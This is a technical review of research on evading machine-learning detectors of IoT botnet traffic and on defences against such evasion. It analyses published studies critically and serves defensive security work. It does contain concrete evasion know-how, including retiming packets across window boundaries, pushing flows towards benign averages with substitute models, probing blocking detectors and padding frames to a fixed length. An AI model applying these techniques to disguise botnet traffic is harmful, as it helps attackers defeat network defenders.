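Timing is the easiest thing for malware to control, because a delayed packet keeps its contents and stays valid, but an attack can tolerate only so much delay. TANTRA, a 2022 method, retimes an attack's packets to match the delays in a network's ordinary traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) gives TANTRA's average evasion rate over eight attacks as 99.99%, but notes that the method sets no bound on how far packets' timing can shift. A flood retimed this way would arrive at roughly the speed of ordinary traffic.

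Ennaji and colleagues' own method, the Phantom State Attack, makes much smaller changes. It exploits detectors that cut time into separate windows, here 2 seconds long, and compute features for each. A packet sent just before a boundary counts towards one window, and a packet sent just after it counts towards the next. (Kitsune lets old packets fade gradually, so it has no such boundary.) The attacker moves a packet only if

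distance to the nearest boundary < min(σ, Δ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gaps in the flow and Δ is a cap of between 0.1 and 1 second.

Suppose a flow has packets at 0.4, 1.2, 1.9, 2.3, 3.1 and 3.7 seconds and is split into two-second windows. The gaps between packets have a standard deviation of about 0.15 seconds. If delays are kept within that amount, only the packet at 1.9 seconds can be moved into the next window. Delaying it past 2 seconds changes the packet counts of the two windows from 3 and 3 to 2 and 4, and also changes their byte totals and gap statistics. The same treatment would barely change the features of a steady flood, because losing a few packets has little effect on a window that contains thousands.

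The attacker never queries the detector and doesn't need a recording of ordinary traffic, but it must guess when the detector's windows begin and how long they last. Bad timing can ruin an attack, as happened with the motion sensor in the AdIoTack trial, although the detector in that trial worked differently.

Ennaji and colleagues applied the method to recorded packets from ToN-IoT and from DataSense, a 2025 dataset from an industrial testbed with 40 devices. They changed the timestamps, reassigned the packets to windows and recomputed five features: the number of packets, total bytes, duration, and the average and spread of the gaps between packets. They never edited a feature directly. They didn't send the altered traffic over a network or measure whether it would still harm its target.

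They trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost on 70% of the flows and tested them on the rest, with five random seeds. Only test flows with at least three packets could be altered. The table gives the share of previously detected attack windows that evaded each model at the largest cap, 1 second.

| Dataset | Attack traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
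| ToN-IoT | DDoS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToN-IoT | DoS | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| ToN-IoT | Scanning | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| ToN-IoT | Password guessing | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| ToN-IoT | Backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| ToN-IoT | Ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| ToN-IoT | Interception* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DataSense | DDoS | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| DataSense | DoS | 79.4% | 91.4% | 81.1% |
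| DataSense | Reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% |
| DataSense | Password guessing | 28.8% | 65.0% | 26.5% |
| DataSense | Malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| DataSense | Web attacks | 7.9% | 13.4% | 6.4% |
| DataSense | Interception* | 24.8% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

*Only about 16 eligible flows.

On ToN-IoT, the attack had almost no effect on the detection of floods, scans or password guessing. Packets changed windows in these categories too, but this seldom altered the features enough to change a label. However, the neural network missed about 41% of the ransomware windows it had detected before the attack. That figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between runs, and the network was already a weak detector of ransomware.

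The DataSense figures for DDoS, 85% to 96%, seem to contradict the ToN-IoT ones because the traffic is different. The DataSense attacks are slowloris attacks, which tie up a server by opening many connections and keeping them open with an occasional packet. A window may contain only a few packets from such a connection, so moving one or two can change the window's features completely.

Moving a packet to another window can also leave its original window empty. The software then produces no record for that window, and the published success rates count this as evasion. Suppose a detector flags ten windows with one packet each, and the attacker moves five of the packets into neighbouring windows. Five windows disappear, which counts as 50% success, but the detector may still raise five alarms, and one can be enough to isolate a device. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that emptied windows account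 for part of the success on this traffic. Their table gives only one rate per model, so readers cannot tell how large that part is.

Large shifts are also easier to notice. When shifts were capped at 0.1 seconds, 83.6% of the altered backdoor traffic passed a combination of four timing checks. At the 1-second cap used in the table, only 34.0% passed.

Ennaji and colleagues compared their timing attack with a method that edits features directly and queries the model after each change. Direct editing evaded detection more often on the backdoor traffic but needed 29,120 queries. They also checked how often each method produced arithmetically impossible feature values. Direct editing did so in roughly 44% to 67% of windows. The timing attack's rate reached 47.7% on ransomware, which is odd because features correctly computed from packets can't be arithmetically impossible. The check probably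 flags some valid windows that contain few packets, and if so, it may overstate the rate for direct editing too.

### Which botnet traffic leaves room

An attacker can do little to alter a flood's traffic when each device has to send a lot. Rearranging the packets cannot hide a high average rate from a detector that measures it over a long enough period and has a sensible upper limit.

Most floods are far smaller than the record one, though, and nearly all of those that Cloudflare stopped in the third quarter of 2026 stayed under one gigabit per second. Spread over a million devices, that is one kilobit per second each, a tenth of what the devices in the AdIoTack trial reflected. An operator with that many devices could keep each one's traffic close to normal, but one who rents out the botnet in small portions, or has only a few thousand cameras, has much less freedom to do so. An outgoing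 flood is also easier to hide in the traffic of a camera that uploads video than in that of a light bulb.

Attackers can change the timing of scans and password guessing more than that of floods, because scans and guessing can run slowly. In ToN-IoT, though, timing shifts of up to a second were far too small to hide them. Slowing them much further would also slow the botnet's growth. If Mirai's early growth was proportional to its scanning rate, scanning at a tenth of the speed would have increased its doubling time from 76 minutes to almost 13 hours.

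Slowloris attacks tolerate changes in timing because they depend on keeping connections open, and a second's delay rarely closes one. Messages between a device and its command server probably tolerate the most change, since they are short and infrequent, and an order to start a flood works just as well if it arrives a few seconds late. The backdoor traffic in ToN-IoT is the closest match to these messages in the experiments, and changing its timing let 17% to 24% of the previously detected windows evade the models.

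## Can an outsider evade a detector it cannot inspect?

The timing attack on ToN-IoT used no information about the detector, and it could not hide a flood. An attacker who knew how the model reacts to different traffic should do better. A botnet operator can't normally inspect the model, but can learn about it indirectly in two ways.

An attacker who cannot inspect a detector can try to evade it by training a substitute model. The attacker records and labels some traffic, trains a model on it, and alters malicious flows until that model labels them benign. The attacker then sends the flows and relies on transfer, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool another. Alternatively, the attacker can query the real detector by sending some traffic, finding out whether it was flagged, then changing it and trying again.

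| | Substitute model | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic needed | Ordinary and malicious traffic similar to the target's | Malicious traffic to alter; examples of ordinary traffic help |
| Knowledge of the features | A good guess | None, because the detector computes its own |
| Visible sign of the detector's decision | None | One for each attempt, often hundreds or thousands |
| Main risk | The altered flows don't transfer, and the attacker finds out too late | An administrator notices the attempts |

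### Substitutes trained on half of the same dataset

Debicha and colleagues tried the substitute route on Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT. Their method moves a malicious flow towards the average benign flow until the substitute accepts it. For each feature it changes, it computes

x′ = Project[x + c · t · d · sign(b − x)]

where x is the original value, b the average value in benign flows, d the distance between the malicious flow and the average benign one, t the number of the round and c a small constant. Project moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

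Suppose a flow lasts 0.2 seconds, the benign average is 2.2 seconds, c is 0.05, and the flow differs from the benign average only in duration. The first round tries 0.3 seconds, the second 0.4, and the tenth and last 1.2. Each round tries all seven combinations of duration, packets sent and bytes sent, so the method tests at most 70 versions of a flow. It runs these tests on the attacker's own model, so the defender never sees them. The algorithm edits flow records rather than packets, although a sender controls all three features.

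The attack cut XGBoost's detection rate for DDoS flows from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For backdoor traffic, every model's detection rate fell from above 90% to below 10%. The changes to the flows were often small. On ToN-IoT, the average change in a flow's duration was between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds, depending on the type of attack and the model.

Debicha and colleagues also tested every pairing of four kinds of model. Besides XGBoost, random forests and single decision trees, they used k-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the commonest label among the most similar training examples. These are the detection rates under attack, without the filter that they propose as a defence:

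| Defender's model | Nearest-neighbour substitute | Random-forest substitute | Decision-tree substitute | XGBoost substitute | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 47% | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Random forest | 56% | 49% | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Decision tree | 55% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| XGBoost | 69% | 53% | 69% | 63% | 64% |

The random forest was the best substitute against all four defenders. Even against XGBoost, it beat an XGBoost substitute by ten points. If this holds generally, an attacker doesn't need to guess which kind of model the defender uses. The result also fits the idea that separately trained models learn the same fragile patterns from similar data.

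But the attacker's and defender's data were extremely similar. Debicha and colleagues split each dataset in half, one half for each side, so both came from the same laboratory, devices and attack software. The models trained on the two halves differed by only about one percentage point in their ordinary scores. In the threat model, the attacker has to study the target from outside, build a similar network and record traffic on it. The experiment skipped these steps and started with a nearly perfect copy. elShehaby and Matrawy had already made this objection to *Adv-Bot*, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers.

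The split matters a lot for this method because the method moves attack flows towards the benign average. If the average flow in the attacker's recordings lasts 2.2 seconds but flows in the target's office usually last 0.1 seconds, lengthening a 0.2-second flood flow makes it look less ordinary there. A defender who retrains on new traffic could widen the gap further. The results are therefore better read as what an attacker could achieve with excellent data than as a prediction of what an outsider would achieve.

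### Why timing alone did so much worse

Against the floods in ToN-IoT, Ennaji and colleagues' timing method had almost no effect: at most 1% of the flood windows that XGBoost had detected evaded it. This looks like a contradiction, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Debicha and colleagues | Ennaji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | 13 features of a flow record | Five features of a two-second window |
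| What the attacker changes | Duration, packets and bytes | Packet timing only |
| Where the change happens | In the flow record | In the packet timestamps, before the software computes the features |
| What guides the attacker | A substitute trained on the other half of the dataset | The flow's own timing and a guess at the windows |

Both studies allowed timing changes of about a second, but the timing method never moves a packet by more than the normal variation in the gaps of its own flow. In a flood flow of five packets in 0.02 seconds, for example, the gaps vary by a few milliseconds at most, so the timing method can barely change it. Debicha and colleagues' method might add a full second to the flow's record, which would cut the rate from 250 packets per second to about five.

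So the comparison can't show how much the substitute contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to test both attackers against the same detector, with the same permitted changes, and give only one a substitute. Some of the success in Debicha and colleagues' experiment may come from stretching very short flows, which could work without any model. To keep up the original flood, a camera would also have to run about 50 of the stretched flows at once, which N-BaIoT's device-wide counts could reveal.

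### Transfer on N-BaIoT

Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, found much less transfer. They trained two convolutional neural networks on N-BaIoT, one with nine convolutional layers and one with fifteen. They then made 250 adversarial examples with each of several methods on one network and tried them on the other. Nearly all of the attacks fooled the network on which the researchers had made them, but few fooled the other one:

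| Attack method | Made on the shallower network, tried on the deeper | Made on the deeper network, tried on the shallower |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, three step sizes | 0–0.3% | 0–2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.0% | 0% |
| L-BFGS (searches for a small change) | 0.4% | 0% |
| DeepFool (heads for the nearest boundary) | 13.4% | 0% |
| Saliency map, larger steps | 100% | 0% |
| Saliency map, smaller steps | Failed on its own network | 99.6% |

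The saliency-map method changes only the few features that most influence the label. It transferred almost perfectly or not at all, depending on the step size and the direction of transfer. An attacker using the larger steps would have succeeded completely against one detector and failed completely against the other, and could not have predicted which from tests on their own computer. When Nowroozi and colleagues replaced the target with an LSTM, a neural network that processes its input as a sequence, the 99.6% success rate fell to 23.6%.

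They also tested transfer between networks trained on different datasets, where success never exceeded 20% and was usually close to zero. These results do not supply the test missing from Debicha and colleagues' experiment, because the other two datasets were a list of domain names, some of them generated by malware, and a set of internet measurements. There is little reason to expect a change that disguises a malicious domain name to also disguise a Mirai flood. An outsider would more plausibly have botnet traffic recorded on a different network, and neither study covers that case.

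The two studies' results may also differ because they choose the direction in which to alter a flow differently. Gradient methods follow the slopes of one model, which another model may not share. Moving a flow towards the benign average makes it resemble ordinary traffic, and any model trained on that traffic is likely to recognise the resemblance. If this is right, the cruder method of moving towards the average should transfer better, though neither team compared the two directly.

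### Learning from what gets through

Querying the real detector avoids the problem of transfer. But the attacker needs to find out what the detector decided, and whether they can depends largely on where the detector is.

A detector in the office where the camera is installed often receives only a copy of the traffic, so the flood leaves the building whether or not the detector flags it. The botnet operator therefore cannot tell whether the flood was flagged unless an alarm isolates the camera, and then the operator loses that device. What the operator learns may not apply to the next device, since N-BaIoT trains a separate model for each one.

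An attacker is better placed when the detector sits in front of the target and blocks traffic. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume a botnet that sends traffic across the internet to a network with such a detector at its entrance. The attacker first sends probes with the sizes and timing of the planned attack but harmless contents. A reply from the destination means the probe got through, while silence means the detector probably dropped it. Liu and colleagues expect such systems to drop individual flows rather than block whole addresses, because many legitimate users may share an address. The attacker could then keep probing from the same devices.

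Their program, NetMasquerade, learns from these replies by trial and error. At each step it picks a packet to retime or a place to insert an extra packet that the target will ignore. A second neural network, trained on more than a million ordinary flows from a public recording, fills in a realistic delay or size. The program earns a reward when the altered flow gets past the detector, minus penalties for changing the flow too much or weakening the attack. It makes at most ten changes to each flow.

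Across six detectors and twelve kinds of attack, an average of 96.65% of malicious flows went undetected. This figure slightly overstates the attack success rate because it includes flows that the detector would have missed anyway. The average was 91.8% against Kitsune and 99.7% for Mirai traffic. A SYN flood evaded Kitsune 93% of the time, even though the program barely changed the distribution of the flood's bandwidth. This suggests that these detectors rely heavily on patterns within a flow and do not simply cap its volume.

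The same experiments show that evasion works less well when the attacker guesses the detector's features wrongly. Han and colleagues' 2020 method, described earlier, imitates the detector's feature calculation. Liu and colleagues set it up with Kitsune's features and tested it on the five other detectors, where on average only 27% to 58% of malicious flows got through.

Against a detector called NetBeacon, NetMasquerade reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70.4% after 500 and 88.9% after 1,000, and the rate usually levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000. When 5% of the replies were misleading, its success rate fell by about six percentage points. Liu and colleagues point out that a single data-centre server handles about 500 flows per second, so the probes would amount to a few seconds of its traffic. They would be much harder to hide on a network where a camera normally contacts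 only a few servers.

Liu and colleagues replayed recorded attacks against their own copies of the detectors and never probed a system in use. Responses from real systems would probably be harder to interpret. For example, a server failing under a flood stops replying, just as it would if a detector had blocked the traffic, so the botnet operator would have to finish probing before the attack began.

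Researchers disagree about how practical it is to query a detector. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) rates queries as moderately feasible in real systems, but warns that sending many raises the risk of discovery. Ennaji and colleagues, in their work on timing, note that operators increasingly log queries, limit their rate and look for suspicious patterns. An attacker could avoid these risks and limits by testing privately on a purchased copy, but only if the product comes with a trained model instead of training a new one on each customer's network.

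### Watching the detector work

One route that elShehaby and Matrawy thought might work is to watch for indirect signs of the detector's reactions, which requires neither a substitute nor the detector's answers. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, tested this by making small random changes to network traffic and recording the detector's response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They then used statistical tests to identify when these measurements shifted and which traffic features seemed to cause the shifts. The four features that stood out were duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second.

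The attack then altered these features in up to 75 small steps. The share of malicious flows that a random forest detected fell from 97% to 44%, and its accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%. The random forest was trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is not an IoT dataset.

The method makes no direct queries, but the attacker still has to send probing traffic to the target and take thousands of measurements. The most informative measurements are hard to get. An outsider can't read the processor or memory use of a well-protected security machine, and can observe delays and lost packets only if traffic passes through the detector. A detector that works on copied traffic causes neither. Ennaji and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box, yet an attacker who could monitor the detector's memory use would already have access to it.

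Their published algorithm also alters benign flows, which a botnet operator couldn't do, and this accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, fell from 97% to 48%. If only the malicious flows had changed, the number of false alarms would have stayed the same and precision would have fallen to about 94%. The algorithm also adds a separate amount to each feature, so the altered packet count, duration and packet rate may not be consistent with one another. The 44% detection rate is the relevant figure, but it is uncertain whether real packets could reproduce it.

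To check whether anyone would notice the altered traffic, they trained an anomaly detector on the measurements and the traffic features. It flagged 16% of the altered traffic, which they took as proof of stealth. But the detector's training data already included altered traffic, which makes that traffic look less unusual. A detector trained only on normal activity would have been a harder test.

### When one feature is enough

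Alani, Mashatan and Miri (2023) report the most extreme result in *Adversarial Explainability*. They rebuilt a published IoT botnet detector, an XGBoost model that classifies single packets using seven features: two measures of length, three port numbers, a set of header flags and a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The model was 99.77% accurate on traffic from a network with smart lights and cameras. After the researchers changed one feature, it detected none of the 228,251 malicious packets.

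Alani and colleagues found the feature with SHAP, a tool meant to help people understand a model's decisions. SHAP estimates how far each feature pushed a given prediction towards "malicious" or "benign". Frame length, the total size of the packet as sent, had the greatest influence by far. It pushed most strongly towards "benign" in a harmless packet of 191 bytes, so they set the frame length of every malicious packet to 191.

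SHAP values for this model are in log-odds. That packet's length contributed −6.79, which divides the odds of an attack by about 890. The average influences of the other six features add up to 6.80, so roughly speaking, all six would have to raise the odds of an attack to cancel out the effect of the length.

Alani and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack, but they computed the SHAP values on the target model itself, using a version of SHAP designed for tree-based models and the entire dataset of 919,920 packets. An outsider could compute SHAP values on a substitute model instead, and might well find the same feature if the substitute had learned from similar traffic. Alani and colleagues didn't test this, so the 0% belongs with the white-box results.

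The altered packets are also slightly unrealistic, because Alani and colleagues changed the frame length but not a second feature, the length of the IP packet inside the frame. On an Ethernet network, the IP length is normally 14 bytes less than the frame length, and malware that padded its packets in the usual way would change both. Such packets might still have evaded the detector, since IP length had the least influence of the seven features, but the experiment didn't test this.

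Padding is easy for a sender, as they point out, but it can slow some floods. A SYN packet usually takes up about 60 bytes, so raising it to 191 more than triples the data the camera must upload for each one. If the camera's connection is already full, the flood drops to less than a third of its former packet rate. Padding would hardly affect scanning and login attempts.

The 0% reflects the weakness of this detector more than the power of adversarial attacks. Alani and colleagues explain that botnet packets tend to be short because they are mostly scans, break-in attempts and brief messages to the command server. The model had learned to associate short packets with botnets. That association held in the recording, but length has almost nothing to do with what makes a packet harmful. Frame length is one of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, and training for accuracy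 favoured it for the reason they gave.

Classifying packets one at a time made the problem worse, because a single packet reveals so little that the model had to rely on superficial properties such as length and port numbers. N-BaIoT uses packet counts, which padding every packet would not lower. But looking at more than one packet doesn't remove the weakness entirely. Debicha and colleagues' method usually disguised DoS flows by changing only their duration.

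## Do defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Alani and colleagues' detector failed because it relied on a feature that any sender can change. Its developers could remove the feature, retrain the model and attack it again to see what it still missed. Many researchers who build defences see evasion in general this way, as a risk to measure and reduce, whether or not anyone can eliminate it. Vitorino and colleagues argue that organisations should simulate realistic attacks to find weaknesses in their own models, use the results to improve the models, and repeat the exercise when they record new traffic.

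According to this third view, the weakness is widespread, but real traffic limits what an attacker can do. This view depends heavily on the measurements. If nobody tried hard to beat a defence, its good score may only give the owner false confidence.

### Why yesterday's attack is a poor test

Suppose a developer adds a filter to the office camera's detector, and in a test it catches every flow altered with the fast gradient sign method. That result doesn't show how hard it would be to find other changes that get past both the filter and the detector.

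An adaptive attack is designed to test whether a defence holds against an attacker who knows it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker learns the new version too. The paper also recommends trying many attacks and counting the best one for each input. If three attacks each get 20% of flows past a detector, with no overlap between them, an attacker who can choose among the attacks gets 60% past it.

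In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences with attacks tailored to each one. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, and most ended up no better than an undefended model. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but the defences' developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

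The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. One defence made a network's output jump erratically when the input changed slightly, so that gradients gave an attacker no useful direction. Adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker could search for them without gradients, much as with decision trees. Where a defence had many parts, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the one or two whose failure would be enough to defeat it. They concluded that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack.

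None of the thirteen defences was a network detector, and the attacker knew everything about the model. A botnet operator usually knows less and can change less of the input. A defence that fails an adaptive test may therefore still stop most criminals, as elShehaby and Matrawy's daily retraining might, but the owner needs to know that this protection depends on the attacker's ignorance.

### Adversarial training

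CERT/CC advised developers to train models on adversarial examples, and this is still the most common defence. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss J on recorded flows. Adversarial training first lets an imaginary attacker make each flow as hard as possible to classify:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with x + δ ∈ A

The inner part is the attacker's problem from earlier, with the same set A of allowed inputs. The outer part adjusts the model to handle the attacker's best input. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, usually using projected gradient descent to generate the attacks. For a botnet detector, it makes sense to alter only the malicious flows.

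How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. If that attack often fails to find adversarial examples that exist, the model doesn't learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences that combined adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone, partly for this reason. The choice of A also matters, because Vitorino and colleagues warn that training on impossible traffic teaches a model distorted patterns and can make it worse on real flows.

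Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered traffic even when the attack used in training is perfect. In the earlier example, the evenness of a flow's packets gave the right label 95% of the time, but malware could easily change it. Adversarial training would teach a model to ignore evenness. If the best remaining feature is right only 90% of the time, the model becomes harder to evade, but its error rate on ordinary traffic doubles from 5% to 10%. On a million benign flows, that means 50,000 more false alarms. Debicha and colleagues say they prefer a filter because adversarial training reduces accuracy and requires more computation.

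Vitorino and colleagues tested adversarial training on the tree-based models described earlier. They added one slightly altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data, then attacked the ordinary and hardened models separately. On Bot-IoT, the attack reduced the ordinary LightGBM model's detection rate to 26.0%, but LightGBM and the other two supervised models stayed above 97% after adversarial training. The isolation forest, an anomaly detector, did not, but it had scored below 85% even before the attack.

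This test was partly adaptive, because the attacker could query the hardened model as it had the ordinary one. However, the same program produced both the attacker's changes and the training examples, and nobody designed a new attack to look for changes that the program does not produce.

The scores also don't reflect false alarms, because they cover only malicious flows. A model that labelled every flow malicious would have scored 100%. Bot-IoT would be poorly suited to measuring the false-alarm rate because it has few benign flows. The selected recording had 477, of which about 143 went into the test set, so a single false alarm would change the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

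*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its method made network classifiers 52.7% more robust without reducing accuracy, and the improvement extended to attackers not included in the training. This is a harder test than repeating the training attack, but it doesn't necessarily show that the defence holds against an adaptive attacker, who would study the hardened model first.

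### Features that are expensive to change

A designer can also make evasion harder by choosing features that the attacker cannot directly set. Debicha and colleagues use 13 flow features, five of which the sender cannot directly set, including the packets and bytes received. If a detector used only those five, their attack would have nothing to edit. But the detector would also lose the duration, packet count and byte count, which are among the clearest signs of a flood.

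A better choice for floods is a feature that the sender can change only by weakening the attack, such as the number of packets a device sends per minute. Pashamokhtari and colleagues similarly gave their random forest an upper limit for each count. An attacker who knows such a limit still has to stay below it. Few other defences still constrain an attacker who knows them, but such limits don't help against scans or messages to a command server, which need very few packets.

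Some published detectors include features that have no lasting connection with an attack at all. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the June 2026 comparison of model types, used 30 features of ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows. They included the time of each flow and an identifier for its record. The study altered the features by up to ε standard deviations and measured accuracy across twelve classes:

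| Model | Unaltered | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.01 | Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.01 | Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The study recommends convolutional neural networks (CNNs) for detectors that are likely to face such attacks. But the network it calls a CNN consists of six fully connected layers, so the results provide little evidence about convolution. All three models performed about equally badly at the largest change.

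The random forest's collapse is surprising because the researchers had designed the altered flows to fool the CNN. In the exact search described earlier, random forests trained on CIC-IDS2017 still detected nearly 99% of attacks after much larger changes. The time feature may explain part of the difference. If the recordings were spread evenly over five days, a hundredth of a standard deviation would be about 20 minutes. A shift that large could make a forest that had learned when each attack took place confuse one attack with another. The study didn't test this, but a botnet operator can't exploit the dates in a laboratory recording.

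It is also unclear how many attacks would have gone undetected. The forest's 26.8% accuracy is about what it would score by labelling nearly every flow benign, since 26.9% of the test flows were benign. But the study reports that it failed almost completely on benign traffic too, which is inconsistent with that explanation.

The study tested no defences and no adaptive attacker. According to the study, an attacker who adjusted to the model's responses might do more damage, but this is irrelevant because the altered flows would produce broken packets anyway. If the packets would be broken, the table is a poor guide to which detector an office should buy.

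### Robust tree ensembles

Robust training can also change how a decision tree chooses its cut-offs. Suppose three benign devices sent 40, 60 and 480 packets in the last second, and two infected ones sent 520 and 900. An ordinary tree would put the cut-off at 500, halfway between 480 and 520, and classify all five correctly. But if an attacker can make an infected device send 50 fewer packets, the one that sent 520 would send 470 and be classified as benign.

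The training algorithm for a robust tree accounts for this move when it chooses the cut-off. With a cut-off of 300, neither infected device can escape detection, but the benign device at 480 causes a false alarm. The algorithm must accept either a possible miss or a certain false alarm, unless it can find another feature that separates the devices better. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* presents a method that lets designers specify how hard each feature is to change, so that training guards most against changes to the easy ones.

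Kantchelian and colleagues instead hardened the whole ensemble. During gradient boosting, they added evading examples to the training data before building each new tree. On handwritten digits, this made the model harder to evade without reducing its accuracy.

Trees have a big advantage in adaptive testing because the exact search already accounts for the best possible attack within set limits on how much the attacker can change the traffic. The result holds only within those limits, so a forest proven safe against an attacker who can send up to 50 fewer packets may still miss one who can send 100 fewer.

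### Filters that look for tampering

A filter adds a second model to identify altered inputs and leaves the detector unchanged. Debicha and colleagues built one from 13 small models, each of which uses a single flow feature. They trained these on unaltered flows and on flows altered by their own attack. Each model estimates the probability that the flow was altered, and the filter gives more weight to models that did better in a trial run.

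The filter was tested with two rules for combining the estimates. The "Bayesian" rule amounts to a weighted average. If the duration model has a weight of 0.3 and gives 90%, while the other twelve share the remaining 0.7 and each give 40%, the result is 55% and the filter flags the flow. Under the other rule, Dempster–Shafer, models that agree produce a stronger combined estimate than any of them gives alone. Two models that each give 70% produce 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

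These are the average detection rates against altered flows from four kinds of substitute model:

| Defender's model | No filter | Weighted average | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

The better rule added between 10 and 19 percentage points. More than a quarter of the altered flows still evaded every model, and the filter made processing take about 2.3 times as long.

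In one of the underlying results, the weighted-average filter oddly reduced the detection rate from 50% to 39% when the attacker used a random-forest substitute against a decision tree. A filter that catches some flows and passes the rest on unchanged can't make the detector behind it miss more. The figures may count only flows that passed the filter, in which case the filter and detector together caught more than the table suggests, or there may be an error.

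The filter also looks at only one feature at a time, so it can't detect records whose packet count, duration and rate are inconsistent with each other. A check for that would catch many feature-space attacks, but not attacks that send real packets, because records computed from real packets are always consistent.

Debicha and colleagues tested the filter only against the attack it was trained to recognise. An adaptive attacker could train a copy of the filter and use only altered flows that fool both the substitute detector and the copy. The original attack tries so few versions of each flow that the extra check would add little computation. How often this adaptive attack would succeed is unknown.

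### Two filters for autoencoders

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, July 2026) reports much higher scores. It presents two filters designed against the PANDA attack, which writes each packet as a row of 235 bits and stacks 235 packets into a square image. The attacker uses an autoencoder trained on benign images as a substitute for the target detector. The attack applies the fast gradient sign method only to the first 32 columns, which record the gaps between packets.

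One filter measures where the autoencoder's reconstruction errors fall:

score = error in the timing columns / total error

If the attacker has altered only the timing, this share should rise. For IP cameras, it averaged about 0.04 before the attack and 0.32 after it, and the threshold was 0.16. The other filter is a small autoencoder that takes only the timing bits as input and flags sequences it reconstructs poorly.

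| | Error-location filter | Timing autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Altered windows caught | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) |
| Clean windows flagged | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |

The error-location filter has a serious weakness that these averages don't show. On a smart bulb, it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans. It missed 111 windows across all recordings, so these two can have contained at most about 150, too few to affect the total. For an attacker who had infected such a bulb, these low detection rates would matter more than the average.

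Neither filter was tested on traffic that a device could send and that would also fool the detector. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back, rounding undid most of the changes, and the detector's scores returned almost to their original malicious values, so they tested the error-location filter on images in memory. With their step size of 0.5, every bit the attack changes ends up at one half, a value that no packet can contain, which may make the images unusually easy to recognise. The timing autoencoder was tested on saved packets, but the original detector would probably have caught most of those on its own.

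The low false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret. The "clean" windows seem to include unaltered attacks, since the study gives clean scores for ARP spoofing, in which one machine impersonates another on the local network. If so, the rate doesn't show how often the filters would flag a household's ordinary traffic.

Bunzel and Siwakoti assume an attacker who doesn't know about the filters and leave adaptive attacks to future work. They acknowledge that both filters check timing because PANDA changes timing. An attacker who altered packet lengths instead might evade both filters.

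Research on other kinds of filter suggests that an adaptive attacker can often get through, but with more difficulty. *Attack as Defense* (2021) flags inputs whose predicted label is unusually easy to change, because adversarial examples tend to lie just across the model's decision boundary. An attacker can respond by pushing the input further into the wrong class. The paper found this feasible, but it required much larger changes, which another filter might notice. In a flood attack, larger changes may also mean sending fewer packets.

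### What the false alarms cost

Filters have the same problem with false alarms as the detectors they protect. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows and 100 altered attack flows. Debicha and colleagues' best combination, XGBoost with the Dempster–Shafer filter, would catch 74 of the 100. They give no false-alarm rate for the filter, so the rates below are assumptions:

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
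|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | 10,000 | 10,074 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 74 | 1,000 | 1,074 | 6.9% |
| 0.01% | 74 | 100 | 174 | 42.5% |

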